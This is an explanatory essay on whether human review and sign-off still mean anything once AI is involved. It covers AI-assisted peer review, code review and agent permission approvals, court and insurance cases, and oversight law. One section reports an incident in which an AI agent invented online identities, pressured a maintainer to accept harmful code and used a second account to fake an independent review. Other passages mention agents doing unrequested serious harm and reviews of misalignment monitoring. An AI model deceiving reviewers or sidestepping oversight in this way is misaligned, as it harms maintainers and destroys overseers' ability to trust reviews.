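AI can also help reviewers without replacing their judgement. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 of a system that commented privately on reviews after people had submitted them. The system prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out where the paper under review already answered their questions, and flagged rude remarks. Reviewers knew the comments came from AI and could ignore them.

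Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure overstates the typical benefit, because the comparison used only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. The revised versions also tended to be longer, which may have influenced the researchers' preference. The feedback had no significant effect on average changes in scores or on acceptance rates.

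Reviewers in the trial used the feedback in different ways. One had objected to a strong assumption in a paper without saying why. After the system asked for an explanation, the reviewer named two earlier studies that didn't make the assumption and discussed how the authors might extend their proof. Another reviewer had complained that a method's applications were too limited, and responded to the feedback by pasting in, word for word, two questions that the system had offered as an example.

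Both reviews became more specific, but only the first reviewer clearly contributed more of their own knowledge. So specific comments can be a poor sign of careful reading, even when the reviewer came up with the original criticism alone.

Still, the trial sensibly had reviewers commit to a judgement before they saw anything from the AI, which should limit the deference people show when a machine's answer comes first. The system also avoided suggesting new ideas, which left the judging to the reviewer.

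### Openly labelled AI reviews

The AAAI conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, went further for its 2026 meeting and produced official AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews were clearly labeled as such for authors and reviewers, contained no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer. The system wrote them all in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

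Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one AI or human review. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors and dwelt more on minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging whether a paper was new or important. The survey was voluntary, and the researchers who ran it had also built the AI system, so these ratings are only a rough guide to the system's quality.

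The answers from reviewers and chairs suggest that people and AI notice different things. About 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% said it hadn't. That's a little surprising, since the AI reviews often seemed to contain useful information. Reviewers may have decided that the extra problems were minor, or the AI may have influenced them without their noticing.

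An official AI review is also likely to be better than one a reviewer gets by secretly pasting a paper into a chatbot. AAAI's system reviewed each paper in several stages, with tools for running code and searching the web. In a test with inserted faults, it caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

When an AI review is labeled, area chairs can count it as one machine's opinion and see which points the human reviewers add. Emi suggests that conferences put a good AI review next to the human ones for this purpose. A reviewer who pastes in a model's output will then often repeat points already on file, so hidden delegation does less damage even when nobody detects it. Reviewers would also have less reason to delegate if they knew the conference already had a better AI review than they could produce.

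But reviewers who read the AI review before forming their own view may follow it. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, that avoids this by showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human reviewers.

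## Code review and agent approvals: records and surveys

Conference reviewers write about a page of text with each verdict, which researchers can search for traces of AI. Software projects keep records of far more reviews, but each record may show little more than that someone clicked a button. GitHub records the reviewer's account, the verdict, the time, the version of the code and any comments. It doesn't record how long the reviewer spent reading, whether they understood the change, or whether a model wrote the comments. The time between a request and its approval is only an upper limit on reading time, since the reviewer may have spent most of it on something else.

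The developer Vivian Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that automatic merges can leave the same trace as a considered approval. However, automatic merges often go through a bot's account, which makes them easier to spot.

GitHub marks each account as a user or a bot but doesn't identify which bots use AI, so Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, had to look up each bot by hand. They found 16 AI reviewers. An agent that works through a developer's own login, like the one at Bashi AI, counts as a user. Researchers can therefore count AI reviewers that work openly, but they can learn almost nothing from these records about people who delegate in secret.

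### Silent approvals before coding agents

People were approving code changes without comment long before AI agents could do it for them. Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024), in *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, studied pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had no review comments. ("LGTM" is short for "looks good to me", the usual comment on a quick approval.) The researchers also checked reviews by hand and judged those without comments to be superficial 3.5 times as often as the others.

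Developers also made more changes after a comment-free approval than after one with comments, so the reviewer's name could end up on code the reviewer had never seen. But the researchers found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the related issues. That is mildly reassuring, although reviewers may have skimmed the changes that were least likely to cause trouble. Voss defends this habit, arguing that a reviewer who approves a trusted colleague's small change with little scrutiny is saving their scepticism for changes that need it.

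These figures are out of date, but they are a useful baseline because they show that an approval without comments is no sign of AI. They also suggest that a comment used to be some evidence that a person had looked at the code, since at those rates roughly six in seven superficial reviews had no comments. Comments are much weaker evidence now that models can write them.

Newer figures from software vendors point to more pressure on reviewers. In *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, Greiler cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the number of pull requests merged without review rose by about 31%. Developers who used more AI also opened more pull requests, so the share that went unreviewed may have risen by less, or not at all. Median review times rose by about 440%, but much of that could be time spent waiting for a reviewer. Salesforce's figures are more suggestive. Its review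 times for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, even as changes regularly grew past 1,000 lines, and the company took this as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage properly with every change. Greiler warns that such companies have a commercial interest in these numbers.

### Who reviews AI-written changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found that 61% had no review. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% had comments only from AI and 10% only from people.

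These numbers don't show how the same projects treat human-written changes, so the researchers made a second comparison using only projects that had both kinds of change in their data.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Of those reviewed: AI only | 59% | 58% | 53% |
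| Of those reviewed: people only | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Of those reviewed: both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| Any human comment, of all pull requests | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, AI-written changes got a review slightly more often than human-written ones. The 61% is high because 74% of AI-written changes in the remaining projects had no review. In many of those projects, one person may be running an agent and merging its work without asking anyone else.

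Someone may still have looked at the pull requests labeled "no review", because Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. They couldn't tell a silent approval from no review at all. By that standard, most approvals in Gön and colleagues' five projects would count as no review. A human probably also silently approved some of the changes that only AI commented on, since Copilot's reviews could not yet count toward a required approval.

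People commented on about the same share of AI-written and human-written changes. When a person commented on an AI-written change, an AI also commented 81% of the time, compared with 46% for human-written changes. People who see a machine's view first tend to follow it, but the counts don't show who commented first. The gap may be partly an artefact of the counting. If the counts include authors' replies, a change reviewed only by a person would be recorded as having AI comments too when the agent that wrote it replied "fixed".

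About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. A person who tells an agent what to fix may well have given it the task, which would make them more like an author than an independent reviewer. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people left about 43 comments per 100 AI-written changes and 74 per 100 human-written ones. The remaining comments include "LGTM" and "thanks", so not all of them are evidence of a check.

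Some automated reviewers were recorded as ordinary users. Duma and colleagues looked for active accounts with bot-like names, inspected them by hand, and removed more than 1,100 of their comments. This wouldn't catch an agent using a developer's own account, so the human share may still be too high. Silent approvals bias it downward, and nobody knows which error is larger. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which could explain some of the differences.

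When an AI reviews AI-written code, it is often reviewing its own. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects and found 928 in which an AI was the first to comment on an AI-written change. In 872 of these (94%), the same agent had written the change. The sample is small, but a reviewer is most likely to repeat the author's mistakes when the same agent does both jobs.

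*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, which found that 118 had AI policies. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use, so only about 60 of the 1,000 projects required disclosure.

### Approving an agent's commands and plans

Developers also give approvals while an agent is still working. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

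The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people aren't reading the requests. If 3% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, but so would someone who refused three in every hundred at random. To tell the two apart, we need to know which requests they refused, or plant bad ones and see whether they refuse them.

Anthropic's 1,053 testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their requests. The rate at which they refused harmless commands is missing, but the 3% of requests that ordinary users refuse can stand in for it if most of those requests were harmless. An approval then lowers the risk slightly. If 1% of commands were dangerous, about 0.9% of approved commands would be. It is hard to get a large effect from these numbers, though they are only a guide to its size because they combine testers in an artificial setting with real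 users.

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that the same users can be critical when they have something worth reading. A plan is also easier to judge than a command, and changing it before the work begins takes less effort. But the two rates measure different things, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add, and a longer proposal gives them more to object to. So a high rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people catch most of the dangerous ones.

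Many users avoid the requests altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. This is risky, but it doesn't create a false record of review, because the settings file shows that nobody looked at each command. It also means that the 97% covers only the requests that people still see. If users have already approved the routine ones in advance, the rest should deserve more attention than average.

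Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where a separate automated check decides on approval, the figure was 2.4%.

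This doesn't show that auto mode cut the risk by more than half. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and those who chose auto mode before it became the default may have been more skilled or done safer work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it depends on how many harmless sessions the safety system flags in each mode. Suppose that in each mode, 10 of every 100,000 sessions do serious harm and the system flags all 10. If it also flags 149 harmless sessions in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the shares of flagged sessions with serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous.

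Something like this could happen if automated sessions run longer and give the safety system more to flag. Longer sessions also give an agent more time to do damage, so the comparison could equally understate auto mode's advantage. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign users to modes at random and count harm across all their sessions. It would also help to know which harmful commands a person had approved, because even with manual approval on, a broad rule can let commands through unseen.

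### What developers say about their own approvals

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Developers who said they reviewed code carefully were only slightly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97.

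A difference this small could easily be due to chance. But the survey is too small to rule out a real difference, since the true odds of approving without close review could be less than half as high among careful code reviewers, or about 40% higher. Approving without close review also isn't always a mistake, as some developers may have been working where a bad command could do little damage. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone known for thorough code reviews is equally thorough when an agent asks to read a password file.

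The habit of inspecting the exact lines an agent had changed did seem to carry over. Developers who did this were less likely to approve certain risky actions, including destructive commands and access to secrets, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting the changes gives people something concrete to check.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The more plausible explanation is that people who let agents act freely see more go wrong, since learning about incidents is unlikely to make people careless.

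The survey may also explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few commands. When developers intervened, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Many also intervened because it had chosen a poor approach or changed too much. Only 34% cited a risky command it was about to run. Developers seem to check mainly whether they'll get what they asked for, and a plan shows this much better than a request to run a single command. Only 20% kept or checked logs of what their agents did, so most would have trouble finding out later what they had allowed.

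All of this relies on people describing their own habits, which some respondents did not do. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because they had been completed implausibly fast. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. Another gave an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", apparently pasted from a chatbot.

### Stricter standards for AI-written code

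Reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, and about 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written ones. Their answers about what they usually do also differed a good deal between the two.

| Usual practice | Human-written | AI-written |
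|---|---|---|
| Approve after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve if tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block approval while part of the change is uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The distrust of tests makes sense, because an agent may have written the tests as well as the code, and the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both. Respondents also said they would put a higher priority on running the code themselves. But they chose about as many methods for checking difficult logic in AI-written code (2.9 on average) as in human-written code (3.0). They described replacing some checks with others, and the check they now relied on most, their own reasoning, leaves no trace in the project's records.

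Reviewers may be less strict in practice. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Telling them that an AI had written it had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Judging one revision is much simpler than reviewing a whole pull request, but the results are a reason to doubt that reviewers will meet the standards they describe in surveys.

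Records of real reviews show slightly longer discussions of AI-written code, but this may not mean that people review it more closely. Zhong and colleagues found that discussions started by a person had 11.8% more comments when the code was AI-written than when it was human-written, which is about 0.2 extra comments on an average of 1.76. The count includes the agent's replies. About two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued after the person's first comments, with the agent joining in, so its replies alone could account for the difference.

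Longer discussions aren't always more careful, either. In one 16-turn discussion, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't, and the exasperated reviewer asked it to say so before making such offers. Comments that sought to understand a change made up 31% of human reviewers' feedback on human-written code, but 17% on AI-written code. Reviewers may have seen little point in asking an agent to explain its reasoning, as the practitioners in the survey also relied less on asking for clarification.

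We also can't tell from the rounds how many reviewers skipped the work. Zhong and colleagues studied only changes that somebody commented on, so the average leaves out reviewers who approved without commenting. If some reviewers worked harder on AI-written code while others stopped reading it, the average discussion would still get longer. With only 6,519 discussions of this kind, all from projects that already used AI reviewers, it is too early to say what most reviewers do.

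### A harmful change that people stopped

Human review can still stop harmful code. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of several agents. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. Although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, it invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

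SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that Sinan Can Demir, a University of Texas at Dallas student with no formal part in the review, publicly warned the maintainer that the change was malicious. The agent, which had written the change, insisted that the code was harmless. It then used a second account it had created to defend the change and claim to have reviewed it. To anyone reading the discussion, this looked like an independent check by another engineer.

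Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI. Its replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", he told Reuters, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and stood by his warning. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the change on security grounds.

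Demir used a model to help with his check but made the judgement himself. He already had a suspicion of his own, and he tested it by watching what the code did. That second source of evidence was valuable because Claude and the agent's model came from the same company and might have shared blind spots.

We can't tell whether the maintainer would have refused without Demir's warning, and most projects can't count on a stranger reading their pull requests. AISI says that in several of the cases it found, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. We also can't estimate from one success how often attacks like this are caught. AISI had logs of everything its agents did, so it would have found out if the maintainer had approved the change, but a project that accepts harmful code from an unknown agent may have no such logs to check.

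## Audits, court orders and insurance decisions: case reports and the rules on human review

A single incident, like the rogue agent's attempt on the open-source project, can show that a failure happens and how, but not how often. Reports of failed sign-offs in insurance, the courts and consulting have the same limit. Most come to light when an outsider had a reason to look and the fault was easy to prove, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Subtle mistakes in signed documents rarely make the news, and neither do delegated checks that gave the right answer. Invented references will therefore be more common in published cases than among failed sign-offs in general.

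### Batch denials at Cigna

The first case concerns PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the US health insurer Cigna that does not involve generative AI. According to the plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), PxDx picks out claims for treatments that do not match preset criteria, and Cigna's doctors then reject them in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. The plaintiffs allege that doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the news site ProPublica had already reported those figures, citing company documents. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) adds the allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month.

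At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One minute per file would have taken 5,000 hours. The 1.2-second average probably comes from dividing the time spent on a batch by the number of claims in it, so it doesn't mean a doctor glanced at every file for a second. If the allegations are true, the doctors approved the output of a rule, while patients had reason to think a doctor had considered their case.

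Signing in batches has a reasonable defence. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the file may not change the answer, and a doctor who had examined the rule carefully could stand behind its results. But the doctor would be signing off only on the rule, and a patient's file may contain something that the codes on the claim leave out.

Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. It has also called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory".

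The court has not ruled on what the doctors did. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd decided only which claims could continue, and at that stage judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) go ahead because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The case was still running in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking to extend its deadlines.

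If the plaintiffs are right, this was the simplest of the three failures, in which the signer doesn't look, and it required only a sorting tool and a large number of claims.

There is broader evidence that reviewers do worse when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid, even though the examiners' added experience should have made them better at the job.

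### Two withdrawn court rulings

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company pointed out that the opinion misquoted earlier cases and got some of their outcomes wrong. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

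The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, although Neals's chambers prohibited it. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out by mistake, and Wingate said his had skipped the usual reviews, which include checking citations.

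Models helped to produce both judges' drafts, and the human checks that should have caught the mistakes did not take place or did not work. Neither judge said that anyone had asked a model to check the ruling, and we don't know how closely either judge had read the text. The judges' admissions are stronger evidence than the allegations against Cigna, but they are the judges' own accounts of embarrassing mistakes.

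A judge's signature has always depended on earlier checks by clerks, who may rely on interns, so it doesn't mean the judge personally looked up every citation. If one of them quietly gives their part to a chatbot, the judge may be unable to tell from the draft. In both cases, the losing side had lawyers with good reason to read the ruling closely. The errors might have stood if the loser had been someone without a lawyer.

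### Deloitte's refund and the auditors' tools

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report that had cost about A$440,000. The report assessed a computer system that helps impose penalties on people receiving unemployment benefits. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that its staff had used an OpenAI model for part of the work.

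This case is hard to classify because a senior person at Deloitte may have approved the report without reading the references, or may have trusted a model's assurance that they were correct. The government also accepted the report, so at least two organizations missed the problem.

The government said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, since the researchers had other evidence, including documents about the system itself. But if a report's conclusions stay the same after several of its sources are removed, they depended little on those sources.

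Company audits depend much more on a signature, because investors rely on an audit partner's opinion without seeing the work behind it. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools for audits. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how these tools affected audit quality.

This doesn't show that audits have become worse, and many of the tools are ordinary data analysis software, not AI. The tools may well help, since software can examine every transaction where a person would look at a sample. But without measurements, the firms can't show whether a partner's signature is more or less reliable than before. They could find out by comparing inspection results for similar audits done with and without a tool, but not by counting how often staff use it.

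### An outside review that added information

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions to be low. It based this on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of harm.

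Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached the same verdict for different reasons. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also read Anthropic's internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

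If METR had reported only "low risk", readers couldn't have distinguished its review from a copy of Anthropic's conclusion. Its reasons added information because they help readers judge how long the verdict will hold. Working safeguards may keep a model safe as it becomes more capable, but if a model is safe only because it can't yet do much damage, the next one needs a new assessment and better safeguards.

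METR's independence is open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR would fail the standards for financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review or removed any passage. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check.

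These are good reasons to be cautious about METR's agreement that the risk was low, but much weaker reasons to doubt its criticisms, because a reviewer too friendly with a company would be more likely to leave criticism out.

METR had more access for a later review, which covered the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers could check much less for themselves this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could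 help other AI developers move faster.

That's a plausible reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's signature much as investors rely on an auditor's. METR did at least list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what they are taking on trust.

Anthropic's report also has a section in which its own model, Claude, reviews the misalignment assessment. Readers can see that the reviewer is an AI judging an assessment of models like itself, and can discount the review accordingly.

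### How many people hide their AI use at work

Surveys can give some idea of scale, which case reports can't. The largest, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Among employees who used AI, 57% said they had hidden their use of it, for example by presenting AI-generated content as their own. 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

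These totals include people who said they did such things "rarely". The 66% who had relied on unchecked output consist of 24% who did so rarely and 42% who did so at least sometimes. About four in ten people engaged in each of the survey's two kinds of concealment at least sometimes.

The survey covers AI use at work in general, not reviews. Someone who lets a chatbot write a routine email without mentioning it counts towards the 57%, but has not misled anyone about having reviewed something. We can't turn a share of employees into a share of sign-offs, because one person may hide AI use once a year and another every day. Under-reporting could also mean the true figures are higher. The answers date from November 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents became common.

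Still, the survey makes it unlikely that only a few careless people delegate work to AI without disclosing it. After adjusting for how often people used AI, Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in careless or inappropriate use, though they warn that their samples did not represent each industry. Employees with AI training reported more such use than those without (63% compared with 46%), but they were also more likely to regularly evaluate AI output critically.

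Banning generative AI did not seem to stop employees from using it. Those whose employers had banned it were the most likely to report breaking rules or uploading sensitive material to public tools (67%, compared with 33% where there was no policy). Part of that gap is unavoidable, because employees without a policy have fewer rules to break. Employers may also have introduced bans after finding a problem.

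### What the law requires of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

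These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will still not cover most code review and peer review.

Suppose a bank uses a high-risk system to assess loan applications and names a trained employee to oversee it. The employee pastes each recommendation into a chatbot, asks whether it seems reasonable, and signs off on whatever it answers. The system's maker may have met every requirement of Article 14 by building a system that a person could oversee, and the bank has assigned someone competent to do so, but no one is providing the oversight that the rules are meant to ensure. A regulator could fairly argue that the bank has failed in its duty if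 it knew about the chatbot or gave the employee no time to do anything else.

Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent checks in its rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. In most cases, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is stricter than requiring a human in the loop. But if both people ask the same model, the record will list two verifications even though the match was really checked only once.

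Data protection law has been in force for longer and deals more directly with sham reviews. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, usually come with a right to have a person step in. Joint guidelines from European data protection authorities state that an organization can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

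By that test, an employee who copies a chatbot's verdict on a loan has not taken part meaningfully, because a second machine has merely checked the first. The employee could well pass by using the chatbot to find weak points, reading the application and then deciding. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even when a person at the lender formally decides whether to lend, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

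Under a similar test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it was taken without "meaningful human involvement". The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene. Organizations therefore have less reason to pretend that a human made a decision, since they can often admit it was automated and offer a proper review to anyone who objects.

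A person who secretly has a model do the review would therefore probably not satisfy the data protection rules, but this would be hard to prove. The applicant sees only a letter, the regulator sees only a named employee and a time, and the bank itself may not know that the employee used a chatbot. Unusually fast decisions could expose some employees, but a careful employee could wait ten minutes before signing.

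### Are the rules asking for something people can't do?

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), and he argues that rules like these rest on a mistake. His first main criticism is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and knowing when to overrule it. His second is that requiring oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can point to a human safeguard that may not work. When something goes wrong, the human overseer then tends to get the blame.

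The experiments described earlier mostly support the first criticism, although people's disagreements with a tool can still show which cases deserve a second look. Human reviewers can also listen to facts that the system never recorded, which people refused a loan or a benefit may reasonably want. Green's evidence is about spotting faults and doesn't show that people are bad at listening. His proposal would still allow human oversight, but an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the proposal before adoption. In principle, it seems right to me that a safeguard officials rely on should have to pass a test, whoever has to collect the evidence.

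In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks that police forces want general-purpose AI to do. They accept that it can work for a narrow tool such as facial matching, which has a known error rate on a defined task. The officer only has to decide whether the match makes sense given everything else the officer knows, not check the tool's workings.

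A language model that summarizes a case file does the officer's analysis. To spot an error in the summary, the officer must already know what a correct one would say or work it out from the file. Relins and Birks argue that the officer doesn't need the AI in the first case, and in the second repeats the work it was meant to save.

Checking work is often much easier than doing it. Writing a legal opinion may take days, but anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a cited case exists. An officer can compare each statement in a summary with the passage it came from. If drafting a summary takes an hour and checking one takes 20 minutes, the force still saves two thirds of the time.

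This reply is weaker when the AI has left something out. To notice that a summary omits a witness's doubts about a date, somebody has to read the whole statement, and by then they have done much of the work. Relins and Birks are right that a force can't have both the full time saving and full oversight. But they also write that a force saves time only to the extent that it relaxes oversight, which describes a trade-off rather than an incoherent idea, and how bad that trade-off is depends on the task.

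Rules that demand more scrutiny only when the stakes are high can fail because reviewers may not know the stakes when they sign off. An officer may skim an incident summary as routine paperwork, and a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child needs protection. The officer may never learn that anyone relied on it.

The Cigna case casts doubt on whether narrow tools keep human review workable. PxDx had one limited job, yet doctors allegedly still signed without looking. A well-defined task makes checking possible, but reviewers also need time to check.

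Relins and Birks recommend that police forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there is enough evidence of how it behaves in specific policing tasks. That would prevent some harm from official systems. But they note that much of the uptake comes from individual staff, who can open a public chatbot without asking anyone. Unless a pause also stopped these staff, some use would continue without the force's knowledge.

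## Training methods that rely on human judgement

AI companies pay contractors to judge their models' answers and train new models on those judgements. Each judgement is a small sign-off, because it records that a person compared answers and found one better. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that employers have dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One contractor said they saw people do it "all the time". If many contractors do this, the new model learns from another model's opinions while its developers believe it is learning from people's.

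### How people's choices train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. First, people assess a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two answers to the same question. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these assessments. Finally, they train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People assess answers only in the first step, and the reward model's scores replace their judgements in the last.

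A common type of reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to choose one answer over the other:

chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 0.85 means that people choose the better-scoring answer 70% of the time.

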